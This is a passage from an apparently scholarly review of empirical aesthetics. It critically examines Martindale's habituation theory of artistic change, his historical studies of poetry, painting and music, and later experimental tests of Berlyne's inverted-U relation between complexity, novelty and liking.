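Another weakness of earlier fatigue theories was that they predicted change but not what the new art would be like. Martindale tried to work this out from the way people get ideas. Following the psychoanalyst Ernst Kris, he divided creative work into two stages. In the first, inspiration, the artist drifts from logical, practical thinking toward the loose associations of dreams and reverie. In the second, elaboration, the artist returns to more logical thinking and shapes the raw material until it makes sense and follows the rules of the current style.

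Martindale called dreamlike thought primary process, a psychoanalytic term he used only as a label. In *The Clockwork Muse* he renamed it primordial cognition and called the traces it leaves in a work primordial content. A poem full of seas, shadows, flight and falling has more primordial content than a poem about a lawsuit.

A poet who needs to be more original than earlier poets can change either stage. The poet can drift further into reverie during inspiration, where less obvious combinations turn up, and polish them as carefully as before, or can polish less. Martindale's example of extreme under-polishing is "chairs the fooding table", which uses ordinary associations but breaks the rules of the language. He expected artists to put off relaxing the rules for as long as they could, because it is the more drastic step. While a style lasts, each poet therefore has to go further into reverie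 than the one before to find something unused, and the primordial content of the poetry rises.

Eventually poets find it easier to change the rules. They may admit new subjects, as Wordsworth did when he wrote about a man who gathers leeches. After centuries of poems about kings and heroes, almost anything about a leech gatherer was new, so Wordsworth did not need to dream deeply to be original. Poets may also loosen the rules for combining things. In nineteenth-century France, two things joined by the word "like" had to resemble each other in some way. Around 1900 poets dropped this requirement, and Paul Éluard could later write that the earth is blue like an orange. The image is startling, but it took little reverie to produce because "orange" comes to mind very easily after "blue". Primordial content should therefore fall when a new style begins, then start to rise again once poets have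 used up the style's easy combinations.

The theory predicts that novelty, complexity and variability should rise steadily over time, while primordial content should rise and fall, dropping when styles change. The second prediction is more distinctive. Many theories of art predict growing complexity, including Herbert Spencer's nineteenth-century doctrine that everything evolves from simple to complex, but few would predict that dreamlike words became rarer when Romanticism arrived.

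Martindale considered three reasons why a style might give way to another, and each implies something different about its last years:

| Why the style ends | Arousal potential in late works | Primordial content in late works |
|---|---|---|
| Least effort: a new style is an easier source of novelty | Still rising | Still rising |
| Exhaustion: no usable combinations are left | Falling, or rising too slowly | Level |
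| Evolutionary trap: very deep reverie makes thought simpler, so it yields fewer new combinations | Level or falling | Still rising |

He favoured the trap explanation, based on a study of the seventeenth-century English metaphysical poets. It also explains why the founders of a new style have seldom worked in the old one, because they have watched its late practitioners fail and never take it up. It fits less well with the predicted steady rise, because a tradition made up of many styles, each ending in a trap, should rise in steps with flat stretches or dips between them.

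### What should slow the rise or reverse it

Martindale set out conditions under which the rise in arousal potential should slow, stop or reverse, because an unbroken rise would have made all art very complex by now.

One factor in how fast an art changes is exposure, because people cannot tire of what they do not see. Berlyne had cited ancient Egyptian painting, which changed extremely slowly, as a difficulty for any theory of this kind. Martindale replied that the Egyptians sealed much of it in tombs. By the same reasoning, furniture should change faster in living rooms than in bedrooms, and everyday clothes faster than formal dress. These are good predictions because anyone with old catalogues could check them.

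The arousal that people get from the rest of their lives also matters. Berlyne and a colleague had found that people favoured complex designs more after sitting in the dark than after looking at something visually rich, although the noise in Nicki's experiment had no such effect. A sudden upheaval such as a revolution should leave people wanting calmer art. Long-term stimulation, such as living in a busy city, should make people want more arousing art, because they get used to a higher level of arousal and need more to rise above it.

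This distinction is hard to apply. Martindale says chronic high arousal speeds up artistic change, but also that extreme and prolonged social chaos could make arousal potential decline, so a city in its tenth year of civil war could be an example of either. He cites evidence that composers' melodies became less original during civil strife, as he would expect. But the same evidence links wars between nations with more original melodies, even though he lists wars among the upheavals that might slow change.

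Martindale's results depend most on autonomy, the degree to which artists work for one another rather than for a wide public. Creative people tend to like more novelty and complexity than others do, and artists tire of art sooner because they see so much of it. The theory therefore predicts that arousal potential will rise quickly in the work of a poet read mostly by other poets, and slowly or not at all in the work of a songwriter who has to fill theatres.

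Other sources of arousal potential also leave less room for novelty. Sacred pictures already move believers strongly, so adding a strange composition would be too much, and they should change slowly. Nudes should also change more slowly than still lifes, and large public buildings more slowly than private houses. A government can force arousal potential down by driving out artists whose work it dislikes, as the Nazis did. A small community may have too few gifted artists to sustain a rise in arousal potential.

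Some of these exceptions make the theory easier to test, but others make it harder. Martindale admits that upper-class women's dresses have become simpler over several centuries, but he argues that the relevant stimulus is the dress together with the woman wearing it, and that simpler dresses reveal more of her. He adds that women now own more clothes, so variety makes up for plainness. He may be right, but nobody can measure the total arousal potential, and anyone with enough freedom to choose what counts toward it can reinterpret any decline as an increase.

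### Similes in the laboratory

In the 1973 experiment, Martindale tried to produce literary change under controlled conditions. People wrote similes, and he treated the series as a small poetic tradition. *The Muse and the Clockwork in the Clockwork Muse*, a set of slides from a retrospective review of his book, reproduces some of the similes. Participants completed openings such as "A pencil is like". One person compared a pencil to an artist's brush, painting paper, another to a yellow cigarette that spreads its cancer on paper, and a third to "the scratchy fingers of an insomniac".

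The similes illustrate both routes to novelty. A pencil and a brush do the same job, so almost anyone could think of that comparison. A pencil and a sleepless person's fingers have much less in common, and the writer had to find a link between them. One answer to "A table is like" was "two chairs". Chairs are among the first things that tables bring to mind, so thinking of this simile needs no deep reverie. It is odd in the same way as Éluard's orange, because it breaks the rule that the things compared should be alike.

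Martindale counts the simulation among the studies that supported him. An experiment of this kind has an advantage over any history of poetry, because wars, patrons and changes in the English language cannot affect how the similes change. However, the similes show only what writers do. To find out whether habituation drives the change, an experimenter would also have to check that readers tired of the earlier similes and liked the later ones better.

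### Counting words in British poetry

The largest of the historical studies covers 109 British poets born between 1490 and 1949. Martindale divided these years into 23 periods of 20 years and ranked the poets born in each by the number of pages they had in the Oxford anthologies of English verse. He took the top two from each of the first two periods and the top five from each of the others. For every poet, he picked 50 pages at random from a complete edition and typed the first eight lines of each page into a computer, which gave about 3,000 words per poet.

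To measure the collative side of arousal potential he built what he called the Composite Variability Index. It adds together seven measurements, after adjusting each for the length of the text and putting them all on the same scale:

| Measurement | What he took it to indicate |
|---|---|
| How extreme people's ratings of the words are, for example on a scale from good to bad | Striking language |
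| How many other words each word brings to mind | Ambiguity |
| Percentage of words that occur only once in the sample | Difficulty |
| Average word length | Difficulty |
| Variation in how often words occur | Variability |
| Variation in word length | Variability |
| Variation in phrase length | Variability |

The scores rose steadily, with F(1, 86) = 178.32 for a straight-line increase. F compares the variation due to the trend with the variation among poets of the same period, and would be near 1 if there were no trend. The differences between periods that the line did not account for were no larger than chance would produce, F(21, 86) = 1.11. These figures imply that a straight line through time accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation among the 109 poets, an unusually strong result for the psychology of art.

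The rise continued through the neoclassical period, when poets called for order and restraint. Two of the seven measurements fell, those for striking language and variation in phrase length, but words became longer and more of them occurred only once, which outweighed the declines. Martindale concluded that the neoclassical poets pursued disorder despite these calls. But the result depends on giving the seven measurements equal weight. A reader who cares more about the rhythm of phrases than about rare words could fairly say that neoclassical verse became more orderly.

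To check whether poetry had become more variable only because English as a whole had, Martindale computed the same index for the *Annual Register*, a yearly chronicle of world events. He took ten samples from every twentieth volume between 1770 and 1970. The volumes did not differ significantly, F(10, 99) = 0.76, and showed no trend. The control is sensible, but it starts too late to provide a comparison for the poetry of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when English was changing fast. Each sample was also only about 270 words long, so the test could have missed a weak trend.

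The index measures word statistics, so a list of long words would score well. It cannot detect whether a metaphor is far-fetched or whether a line would have surprised someone who had read everything published the year before. It also treats variability as a fixed property of the text, whereas novelty in Berlyne's sense depends on what the reader has already met. That is defensible if novelty and variability go together over the long run, but Martindale assumed this and did not test it with readers of any period. The choice of poets is also a problem, because modern anthologies contain the poets whom modern editors admire, whereas his theory describes selection by earlier readers.

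Martindale measured primordial content with a dictionary of 3,647 words in 43 categories. A computer counted the words he associated with dreamlike thought, such as words for dreaming, flying, shadows and water, and subtracted a score for words he associated with logical thought. Independent evidence supports the measure, since scores were higher in stories people wrote under the influence of marijuana than in stories written after a placebo, and higher in younger children's stories than in older children's.

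In British poetry, primordial content rose over the centuries, with waves on top of the rise. It tended to drop at the start of the Tudor, Jacobean, neoclassical, Romantic, post-Romantic and modernist styles. Martindale removed the long-term trend and found that the best prediction for a period came from the score two periods earlier:

P(t) = −0.48 × P(t − 2)

Here P is the amount by which a period's primordial content lies above or below the trend. If one period is 1 point above the trend, the poets born 40 years later should be about half a point below it. This pattern fits a wave 80 years long and suggests that poetry responds to earlier poetry. The equation accounts for only 27 per cent of the variation from period to period. The match with the history of styles is also weaker than it sounds, because a wavy line falls about half the time anyway and scholars disagree about when a style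 begins.

### Rating paintings and playing tunes

Because computer word counts cannot be applied to paintings, Martindale used human raters for Italian art. He divided the years from 1330 to 1729 into 20 periods and chose the four most eminent painters born in each, judging eminence by the space they received in biographical reference works. For each painter, he used one painting that showed at least one person but was not a portrait. He showed colour slides of the 80 paintings in random order to 51 people without artistic training, who rated them on 24 scales such as simple to complex and relaxed to tense. Paintings that scored as complex also tended to score as active, tense and disordered, and he combined these scales into a measure of arousal potential.

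This score also rose, but only slightly, and the increase was statistically significant by a small margin (F(1, 60) = 4.88). A linear trend across painters' birth dates accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in how arousing modern viewers found the Italian paintings, a tenth of the figure for poetry.

Primordial content fit the theory better. The raters scored it on scales such as natural to unnatural. It rose and fell in waves of roughly 120 years, dropping at the start of the late Gothic, Renaissance, baroque and rococo styles. An equation using the scores from one and three periods earlier accounted for 54 per cent of the variation between periods.

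Martindale and his colleague Uemura studied 252 musical themes by French, German, British and Italian composers born between 1490 and 1909. They chose the three most eminent composers from each country in each of 21 periods and took one theme of three to six bars from each composer. A professional violinist recorded the themes, and three groups of listeners each rated a third of them on 13 scales, such as complexity and tension. The researchers also measured melodic originality, scoring a theme as more original when its steps from one note to the next were rarer in the whole collection.

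This measure compares every theme with all the others, including those written centuries later. A melody from 1550 gets a low score if its steps are common in Mozart, who had not yet been born. The score therefore measures how unusual a theme is in European music as a whole, whereas testing the theory requires a measure of how unusual it was to its first listeners. A solo violin also leaves out the harmony and the orchestra, where much of the growing dissonance of Western music occurs.

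Across the four countries, arousal potential rose, with a linear trend of F(1, 168) = 49.60 and a significant bend. It rose throughout in British and German music and almost throughout in French music, but in Italian music it rose and then fell. Martindale explained the fall by saying that many later Italian composers wrote operas for a large public and so lost autonomy. This agrees with the theory, and opera did draw crowds, but he offered the explanation after seeing the result and did not measure the size of any country's audience. Primordial content in Italian music also varied without regard to changes of style. He explained this differently, saying that "Italian music" was really several local traditions, such as those of Rome and Venice, which changed at different times.

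The three sets of results differ a good deal in strength. The last row below is worked out from the published figures:

| | British poetry | Italian painting | European music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists born | 1490–1949 | 1330–1729 | 1490–1909 |
| Sample | 109 poets | 80 paintings | 252 themes |
| Source of the score | Word statistics | Modern viewers' ratings | Modern listeners' ratings and note statistics |
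| Straight-line trend, F | 178.32 | 4.88 | 49.60 |
| Share of the differences between periods that the line accounts for | 88% | 25% | 54% |

The trend is strongest where a computer did all the scoring and weakest where the score came from people's impressions alone. This may be because viewers' ratings are noisy and the sample had only one picture per painter. Another possibility is that word statistics reflect something that changed steadily over the centuries but has little to do with arousal, such as the vocabulary available to an educated writer.

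In all of these historical studies, Martindale measured the works and inferred the audience's arousal and habituation. The viewers and listeners who took part were his own contemporaries, so we cannot infer from their ratings how a painting struck a Florentine who had grown up with the works that preceded it. According to the theory, their responses should differ, because the Florentine had tired of the older style and the modern student, who seldom looks at either style, had not. Habituation would explain the rise in British poetry, but the rise would also appear if poets simply wanted to sound different from their teachers and readers tolerated it.

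### The American short story

In their study of short stories, Martindale and Martindale came closest to asking readers about what the word counts leave out. They chose the form because they expected story writers to be less autonomous than poets, since story writers depend more on readers for their income. They analysed about 1,340 words from each of 75 American stories dating from 1820 to 1985, including Irving's "Rip Van Winkle" and work by Ursula Le Guin.

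The variability index fell during the nineteenth century and rose during the twentieth, rather than rising steadily. Martindale and Martindale suggested that arousal potential as a whole had probably not fallen. They argued that nineteenth-century authors got it from exotic places, colourful characters, dialect and plot, and so could simplify their sentences, since writers do only as much as they need to. They acknowledged that the index does not measure incongruous metaphors, surprise or suspense.

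They then had 40 male undergraduates each read one of 17 stories, one for each decade or part-decade. After each fifth of the story, the students reported how much suspense, curiosity and surprise they felt. Suspense was somewhat higher in later stories, but its correlation with date, 0.27, was not significant at the usual level. Curiosity and surprise did not increase. Over time, suspense rose at the beginnings and ends of stories and stayed the same in the middle.

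The results from these readers provide little support for the theory. The explanation requires that some other source of arousal potential increased between 1820 and 1900, while the index was falling. A weak correlation across the whole period to 1985 could come entirely from the twentieth century, when the index was rising. Two or three students per story are also too few to distinguish the effect of a decade from that of the single story representing it.

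### Whether the rise can go on

Kozbelt (2021), in *The Aesthetic Legacy of Evolution*, writes that the evidence in *The Clockwork Muse* shows arousal potential always increasing over time. Later Italian music and nineteenth-century American stories are exceptions, though Martindale had an explanation for each. Kozbelt also reports that Martindale unequivocally denied that the increase could continue forever. Martindale argued that as one style replaces another, disorder builds up until artists can no longer communicate anything to an audience, and the tradition dies. In 2009 he declared that the high arts were already extinct.

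Habituation alone does not lead to this ending. In the table of four generations, the audience adapts as fast as the artists change, so a fortieth generation would enjoy its works as much as the first. The tradition can end only if something else limits it. One limit is that no poem can be less predictable than a string of words drawn at random, so poets who reached that point could go no further. Long before then, readers might stop understanding the poems, and more familiarity with difficult verse would not help.

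## Tests of the inverted U since 1988

Martindale based his history of art, *The Clockwork Muse*, on Berlyne's inverted U, but his laboratory was finding evidence against the curve before the book came out. In 1988 he and his colleagues Moore and West asked a group of women to rate how much they liked 171 words, on a scale from −10 to +10. The researchers treated rare words as more novel than common ones, but the ratings did not show the peak at middling rarity that the inverted U predicts.

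### Martindale's experiments on Berlyne's theory

In 1990 Martindale, Moore and Borkum published seven more experiments in *Aesthetic preference: Anomalous findings for Berlyne's psychobiological theory*. The experiments tested Berlyne's claims that preference peaks at a moderate level of arousal potential, that different sources of arousal potential add together, and that collative variables such as complexity matter most.

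The first experiment produced the peak Berlyne predicted. Thirty-three men rated random polygons with 5, 8, 10, 13 or 20 turns, in 14 sizes, and liked those with 10 turns best, as Munsinger and Kessen's participants had. For the second experiment, Martindale and his colleagues widened the range of both turns and sizes, which should have made a peak easier to see, but liking followed a straight line. Complexity accounted for 15.8 per cent of the variation in liking in the first experiment and 10.7 per cent in the second.

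Polygon size had no appreciable effect on liking in the first experiment. Berlyne's theory predicts that, if larger shapes are more arousing, people should prefer fewer turns in large polygons than in small ones. This result is weaker evidence against the theory than the loss of the peak in liking, because making a polygon larger may add little arousal.

In the third experiment, 40 women rated 14 polygons for how likeable, meaningful, orderly and complex they were. Liking correlated with complexity, but more strongly with meaningfulness. Martindale and his colleagues concluded that the number of turns had mattered only because people find meaning more easily in some shapes than in others. Another experiment with polygons, one with drawings and one with representational paintings gave the same result. For a set that mixed abstract and representational paintings, complexity predicted liking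 better than meaningfulness did, but liking still did not form an inverted U against either property.

These results count against the claim that collative variables matter most, though ratings alone cannot establish causation. For example, a person who likes a shape may look at it for longer and so find more meaning in it.

Martindale, Moore and Anderson tested the theory again in 2005 with two experiments in *Empirical Studies of the Arts*. They added stimulation unrelated to the things people were judging, to see whether it would add to total arousal. None of Berlyne's predictions held. Liking was mostly monotonic, meaning that it only rose or only fell as a property increased. Increasing one source of arousal generally did not lower the preferred level of another. The extra stimulation did affect liking, but apparently by distracting people. Decades earlier, Nicki's laboratory had also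 found that white noise did not make people prefer simpler patterns.

Another problem with the idea of a single total is that the bodily signs of arousal do not rise and fall together, as Neiss pointed out in a 1988 review. One person's heart may speed up while their skin conductance hardly changes, and another person may show the reverse. If there are several kinds of arousal, a noisy room and a strange picture may not add to the same one.

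### Art history without a peak

If the relationship between arousal potential and liking is mostly monotonic, Martindale's explanation of art history loses one of its two premises. Whether the other premise, habituation, is enough depends on whether liking rises or falls as arousal potential increases.

If liking rose with arousal potential and never turned down, poetry would still escalate, because familiarity lowers the arousal potential of every existing work. But it would be harder to explain why the escalation took British poets more than four centuries. A peak would slow them down, because a poet who went too far would lose readers. If there were no peak, readers should always welcome the most arousing poem on offer, and the first poet to write it should win. Martindale's principle of least effort could explain the slow pace, since poets who change only as much as they must will move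 in small steps.

If liking instead falls as arousal potential rises, people should like old works more and more, because repetition lowers the works' arousal potential. Artists would then have no reason to keep raising the arousal potential of new works. Art would change only if boredom reduced pleasure directly, whatever the level of arousal, and that would not explain escalation.

Recent experiments on repeated listening show little boredom. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* started from the idea, similar to Dember and Earl's, that listening moves the peak toward greater complexity, so that only complex music should gain from repetition. Instead, liking rose with repetition for both simple and complex music. In *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert played 94 people five pieces in a range of styles, each ten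 times over three weeks. Liking rose in a straight line with familiarity, but formed an inverted U against both complexity and how unusual the music sounded.

Ten hearings are few compared with a lifetime of hearing sonatas, and liking may well decline later. But Martindale's theory requires boredom to outweigh the initial gain from familiarity, and these listeners had not reached that point. Habituation could drive artistic change without an inverted U, but only if people tire of whole styles over the years, which a three-week experiment cannot test.

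### The same piano music, three different curves

Psychologists have used ratings of beauty, pleasantness and liking more or less interchangeably as measures of hedonic value. In *Berlyne Revisited*, Marin, Lampatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether the choice of measure matters. They played 92 excerpts of nineteenth-century solo piano music, each 15 seconds long, to 77 women who were not musicians. All the women rated how familiar and how complex each excerpt was and how aroused they felt. One group of 26 also rated the excerpt's beauty, a second group of 25 rated the pleasantness of their emotional experience, and a third group of 26 rated how much they liked the excerpt. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

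The groups agreed almost perfectly about complexity, with correlations of 0.96 between their average ratings. They also agreed that complex music was more arousing, with correlations of about 0.85 between complexity and arousal. These results supported this part of Berlyne's theory well, at least for self-reported arousal. But the three measures of hedonic value changed in different ways as complexity increased. Beauty rose and then fell, pleasantness fell throughout, and liking rose once the researchers had allowed for familiarity.

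The curve for beauty, before any adjustment for familiarity, was

B = 0.9 + 1.58C − 0.18C²

where B is the average beauty rating and C the average complexity rating. It peaks where C is about 4.4, almost exactly the complexity of the average excerpt. The peak is real enough to be statistically significant, but it is shallow. About two thirds of excerpts would normally lie within one standard deviation of the average, here from about 3.5 to 5.2, and across that range the curve drops by at most 0.15 of a point from its maximum. Complexity accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in beauty. The bend remained significant after the adjustment for familiarity (p = 0.037).

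For liking, the adjustment changes the conclusion. The raw correlation between complexity and liking was 0.04, or practically nothing. But people strongly preferred excerpts that sounded familiar (0.75), and these tended to be slightly less complex (−0.21), so familiarity was hiding some of the appeal of complexity. The standard correction is

r = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

where r₁ is the correlation between complexity and liking, r₂ that between familiarity and liking, and r₃ that between familiarity and complexity. The rounded figures give (0.04 + 0.16) / 0.65, or about 0.3. Marin and colleagues, working from the full data, got 0.29. This estimates how liking would vary with complexity if all the excerpts sounded equally familiar. A concert promoter who wants to know which of these pieces people will like has more use for the raw figure, which gives no reason to prefer simple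 or complex ones.

The adjustment for familiarity may also be too large. Almost none of the women listened to classical music often, so a high familiarity rating may have meant that a piece sounded like something they knew. If liking a piece also makes it feel familiar, removing the effect of familiarity removes some of the liking too.

Marin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pictures on 206 other women. The pictures were 96 photographs of everyday scenes, the same photographs turned into cartoons by computer, and 96 representational paintings, mostly from the nineteenth century. Each woman saw one set, each picture for five seconds, and gave one of the three kinds of hedonic rating. These are the correlations with complexity after the adjustment for familiarity, with the music added for comparison:

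| | Photographs | Cartoons | Paintings | Piano music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26* | Rises, then falls* |
| Pleasantness | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.26* |
| Liking | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.29* |

\* statistically significant

The wording of the question hardly mattered for photographs, because ratings of beauty, pleasantness and liking all correlated with one another above 0.9. The correlation between beauty and pleasantness was 0.73 for paintings, and the correlation between liking and pleasantness was only 0.59 for music. People evidently separate these judgments more for art. A painting of a shipwreck, for example, can be beautiful but unpleasant.

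The music results call for caution because different women answered each question, and the groups differed slightly. Those who rated liking listened to classical music more often than those who rated beauty, which may have made them more tolerant of complexity. Marin and colleagues also picked the excerpts to cover a wide range of emotions, so complex pieces may have scored low on pleasantness because many were stormy or sad.

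Such slopes can be unstable. Marin and Leder's *Examining Complexity across Domains* (2013) used longer versions of the same excerpts and found that pleasantness rose with complexity among men but had no relation to it among women. In 2016, women rated the more complex excerpts as less pleasant. This negative slope therefore needs another replication before anyone relies on it. The finding that the slope depends on the question asked is stronger, because the difference between liking and pleasantness is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

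Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, similarly object that most researchers ask only about liking, which could mean either pleasure or interest. Two experiments can then appear to contradict each other because participants in one took "like" to mean "find pleasant" and participants in the other took it to mean "find interesting".

"Complexity" also covers several properties. In 2010 Nadal Roberts and colleagues separated the number and variety of elements in a picture from their disorganisation and from asymmetry. Beauty rose with the number and variety of elements. It mostly fell as disorganisation increased, with a slight rise at the highest levels, and followed an inverted U only for asymmetry. Van Geert and Wagemans (2018), in *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, call this evidence preliminary. But it would help to explain why the visual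 studies they reviewed found curves of different shapes, including an inverted U for drawings of house fronts, a steady rise for snowflakes and an upright U for solid objects.

### The peak among 88 chairs

Most of these experiments varied complexity. In *Effects of Novelty and Its Dimensions on Aesthetic Preference in Product Design* (2012), Hung and Chen tested novelty instead and found that preference followed an inverted U.

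Hung and Chen thought earlier studies had shown people the wrong sets of objects. If all the chairs are fairly ordinary, people can only show whether they like a little novelty. If the set includes stools, sofas and office chairs, one person may compare a chair with a stool and another may compare it with a sofa, so their novelty ratings mean different things. Hung and Chen therefore asked 34 design students to draw the first chair that came to mind. Twenty-five drew a similar chair with four legs, a flat seat and an upright back, and 24 of those had no arms. Starting from that design, the researchers collected 523 photographs and narrowed them to 88 chairs that ranged from very typical to very strange.

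Sixty students then sorted the photographs into nine groups from typical to unique, and again from ugly to beautiful. An inverted U fitted to the average scores accounted for 18.3 per cent of the variation in beauty. A straight line accounted for only 1 per cent, so a linear analysis alone would have shown almost no relationship between novelty and beauty.

The remaining 82 per cent also matters, because moderately novel chairs ranged from ugly to the most beautiful of all. A designer who aims for moderate novelty avoids the dullest and strangest chairs but can still produce an ugly one.

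The students also sorted the chairs from simple to complex, from rational to emotional and from traditional to modern. All three scales correlated strongly and positively with novelty. Beauty formed an inverted U against complexity and against emotion, which this kind of research associates with curved and organic forms. Beauty rose linearly with how modern a chair looked, and this relationship accounted for 16.1 per cent of the variation, nearly as much as the curve for novelty. But what looks modern changes over time. Hung and Chen note that angular products looked modern in the 1980s and organic forms did later. People who like whatever looks modern will therefore keep liking new designs, which need not become more complex or extreme.

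### Counting the music studies

At first sight, the case for the inverted U looks much stronger in music. In *Back to the inverted-U for music preference* (2017), Chmiel and Schubert classed 50 of 57 studies from the previous 115 years as compatible with the curve, five as mixed and two as incompatible.

Chmiel and Schubert counted a study as "compatible" if its results fitted the whole curve or a segment of it. Under this rule, rises, falls and peaks in liking all support the theory, and few possible results could count against it. The review therefore shows that most findings can be reconciled with an inverted U, but not that 50 studies observed liking rise and then fall.

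Chmiel and Schubert also point out in *Emptying rooms* that, in the few studies using extreme music, ratings stayed close to the minimum on later hearings. This suggests a limit to the model, which predicts that very strange music should become less unpleasant each time people hear it, because repetition lowers its arousal potential.

This result is evidence against a simple arch, which keeps falling at the right-hand end, because people should then like a piece more as it becomes familiar. It is less of a problem for Berlyne's own version, in which both the reward and aversion systems level off. With the values used earlier to illustrate his curve, a piece at an arousal potential of 9 would improve from −0.32 to −0.10 if familiarity lowered its arousal potential by 1. A piece at 15 would stay at −0.50, so people could hear it several times without disliking it any less. But this explanation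 works only for music far beyond the point where pleasure turns to displeasure, and nobody can say where on the axis a given piece of noise music lies.

### When an average hides two tastes

An inverted U in the average ratings need not describe anyone. Suppose that half of an audience likes pictures more as they get more complex and the other half likes them less:

| Complexity | Group A | Group B | Average |
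|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

The average peaks at level 3, which is nobody's favourite. The peak appears because each group's liking changes little near its favourite end and drops steeply toward the other. Many people's tastes may well look like that. Someone who loves busy pictures may hardly notice whether a crowd has forty figures or fifty, but is bored by a blank wall. If each group's liking followed a straight line instead, the average would also be a straight line, with no peak in the middle.

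If this audience chose between pictures instead of rating them, the result would be different. For any two of the five pictures, one group would pick the simpler one and the other group the more complex one, so the vote would always be a tie, even though the ratings peak clearly at level 3. A researcher could therefore find an inverted U or no preference in the same people, depending on the method.

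In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) asked 30 people to rate computer-generated grey images, then grouped them automatically by their ratings. The overall inverted U was a combination of different individual curves. In one group, liking fell as the images became more complex. In *Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder*, the experimenters scrambled the squares of a chequerboard in steps of 10 per cent, and in a second experiment they did the same with the directions of short lines. Most people favoured either the orderly patterns or the scrambled ones. For fractals, patterns that repeat their structure at smaller scales, people on the whole prefer intermediate intricacy, but according to Van Geert and Wagemans, some subgroups follow an inverted U while others show a steady rise or fall.

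Individuals also have peaks, which differ from person to person. A 2024 study of groove, the urge to move to music, found that a curve fitted ratings of pleasure better than a straight line. In *Predictive coding in musical anhedonia*, people who find music more rewarding had peaks at higher levels of complexity. The correlation was only 0.2, so this trait accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in where people's peaks lie. Training matters too, as Witek, Matthews and colleagues found when they varied harmonic complexity in *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords*. Francès had found a similar split between students and manual workers in 1976.

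### When a fitted curve counts as a peak

The usual test for an inverted U is to fit an equation with a squared term, like the one for the beauty of piano music, and check whether that term is significantly negative. This test is too easy to pass. Take seven pictures of increasing complexity with average ratings of 2.0, 3.2, 3.9, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5. Liking never falls. Yet the best-fitting equation of this kind, with C for complexity, is

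Liking = 1.04 + 1.22C − 0.106C²

The quadratic model's squared term is significant (p < 0.01), and the curve peaks at a complexity of 5.7 and then declines. The decline comes entirely from the equation, because a parabola curved enough to fit the early ratings must eventually turn down, regardless of the later ratings.

Simonsohn's two-lines test avoids this mistake. The researcher divides the horizontal axis at a break point and estimates a separate slope on each side. The data support an inverted U only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second significantly negative. In the example both slopes are positive, so the data do not support an inverted U. Researchers could apply this test to ratings of chairs, piano pieces and polygons. A published curve that has not been tested this way shows only that the relationship with liking is curved, not that liking falls after a peak.

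When stimuli cover too narrow a range, an inverted U cannot be distinguished from a straight line. *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning* reports how much listeners liked melodies that differed in how unexpected their notes were on average. An inverted U (p = 0.033) and a straight line (p = 0.041) were both significant and fitted about equally well, possibly because the melodies did not differ enough in this respect.

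Even where the curve is statistically significant, it explains a modest share of the variation in people's judgments. It accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the beauty ratings of the piano music and 18 per cent for the chairs. In *Subjective judgments of rhythmic complexity in Parkinson's disease*, it accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in how much people liked rhythms, among both patients and healthy people. These figures are not strictly comparable, since some are based on average ratings for each item and others on individual ratings, but none is large enough to make complexity or novelty the main reason people like things.

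How complexity is measured can also distort the curve. Forsythe, Street and Helmy (2016), in *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity*, warn that people rate a meaningless shape as less complex once they have become familiar with it. Asking the same person about familiarity and complexity may therefore mix the two, and Marin and colleagues asked the same women about both. Forsythe and colleagues prefer to measure complexity by how far a computer can compress the picture file, since a repetitive picture needs less data than an irregular one. For line drawings, this measure had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings. Because it does not depend on what the viewer has seen before, it is better suited to measuring the picture itself than to measuring how complex the picture seems to that viewer.

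Forsythe and colleagues say that Berlyne's theory predicts poorly because nobody can determine where the peak will be. Neiss made a similar objection in 1988, writing that the inverted-U hypothesis could be refuted in principle but had become immune to refutation in practice. Several researchers who found that liking only rose as complexity increased have said that their stimuli were not complex enough to reach the peak.

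Such explanations are sometimes right, but they need a separate check. An experimenter could find each person's peak with one set of pictures, fix its position on a measured scale of complexity, and then predict how the same person will rank a second set. Someone whose peak is at 4 should prefer a picture at 4 to one at 2 or 6. If the peak moves whenever the pictures change, it depends on the set rather than the person. Heyduk came close to such a test when he used each student's favourite piano piece to make predictions about repetition, but the predictions had little success.

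## Typicality, ease of processing and learning

Martindale's alternative to the theory he was attacking was that people like good examples of a category. He held that much of what looks like an effect of complexity comes from typicality, which is how close an item is to the average or best example of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

He explained this preference by how the mind recognises things. Perceiving an object activates mental units that represent it, and stronger activation gives more pleasure. People have met thousands of ordinary chairs and few beanbags, so the ordinary chair produces more activation. This also explains the appeal of triangles in Munsinger and Kessen's experiment, because every triangle is an acceptable example of its kind. That result had been a puzzle for Berlyne's theory.

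Hung and Chen's students found moderately novel chairs more beautiful than the most typical ones. If typicality were all that mattered, liking would have fallen steadily as novelty increased, because new things are seldom typical. Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen (2003) reconciled this result with the preference for typical things in three studies of consumer products. Typicality and novelty each had little relation to liking on their own, but each clearly raised liking when the researchers held the other constant.

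The correction for familiarity that Marin and colleagues applied to piano music shows how this can happen. Suppose that liking has a correlation of only 0.1 with typicality and 0.1 with novelty, and that typicality and novelty have a correlation of −0.9 with each other. The correlation between novelty and liking with typicality held constant is then

(0.1 + 0.09) / √(0.99 × 0.19) = 0.44

These figures are invented, but they show how the real effects of novelty and typicality can mask each other. An unusual handle makes a kettle more appealing because it is new, but less appealing because it looks less like a kettle, so a researcher who measures only novelty sees almost no effect.

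Hekkert and colleagues also found that experts and non-experts gave typicality and novelty the same relative weight. To check whether people call a product typical because they like it, the researchers replaced direct judgments of typicality with central tendency, a product's average similarity to all the others in its category, and found the same effect on liking.

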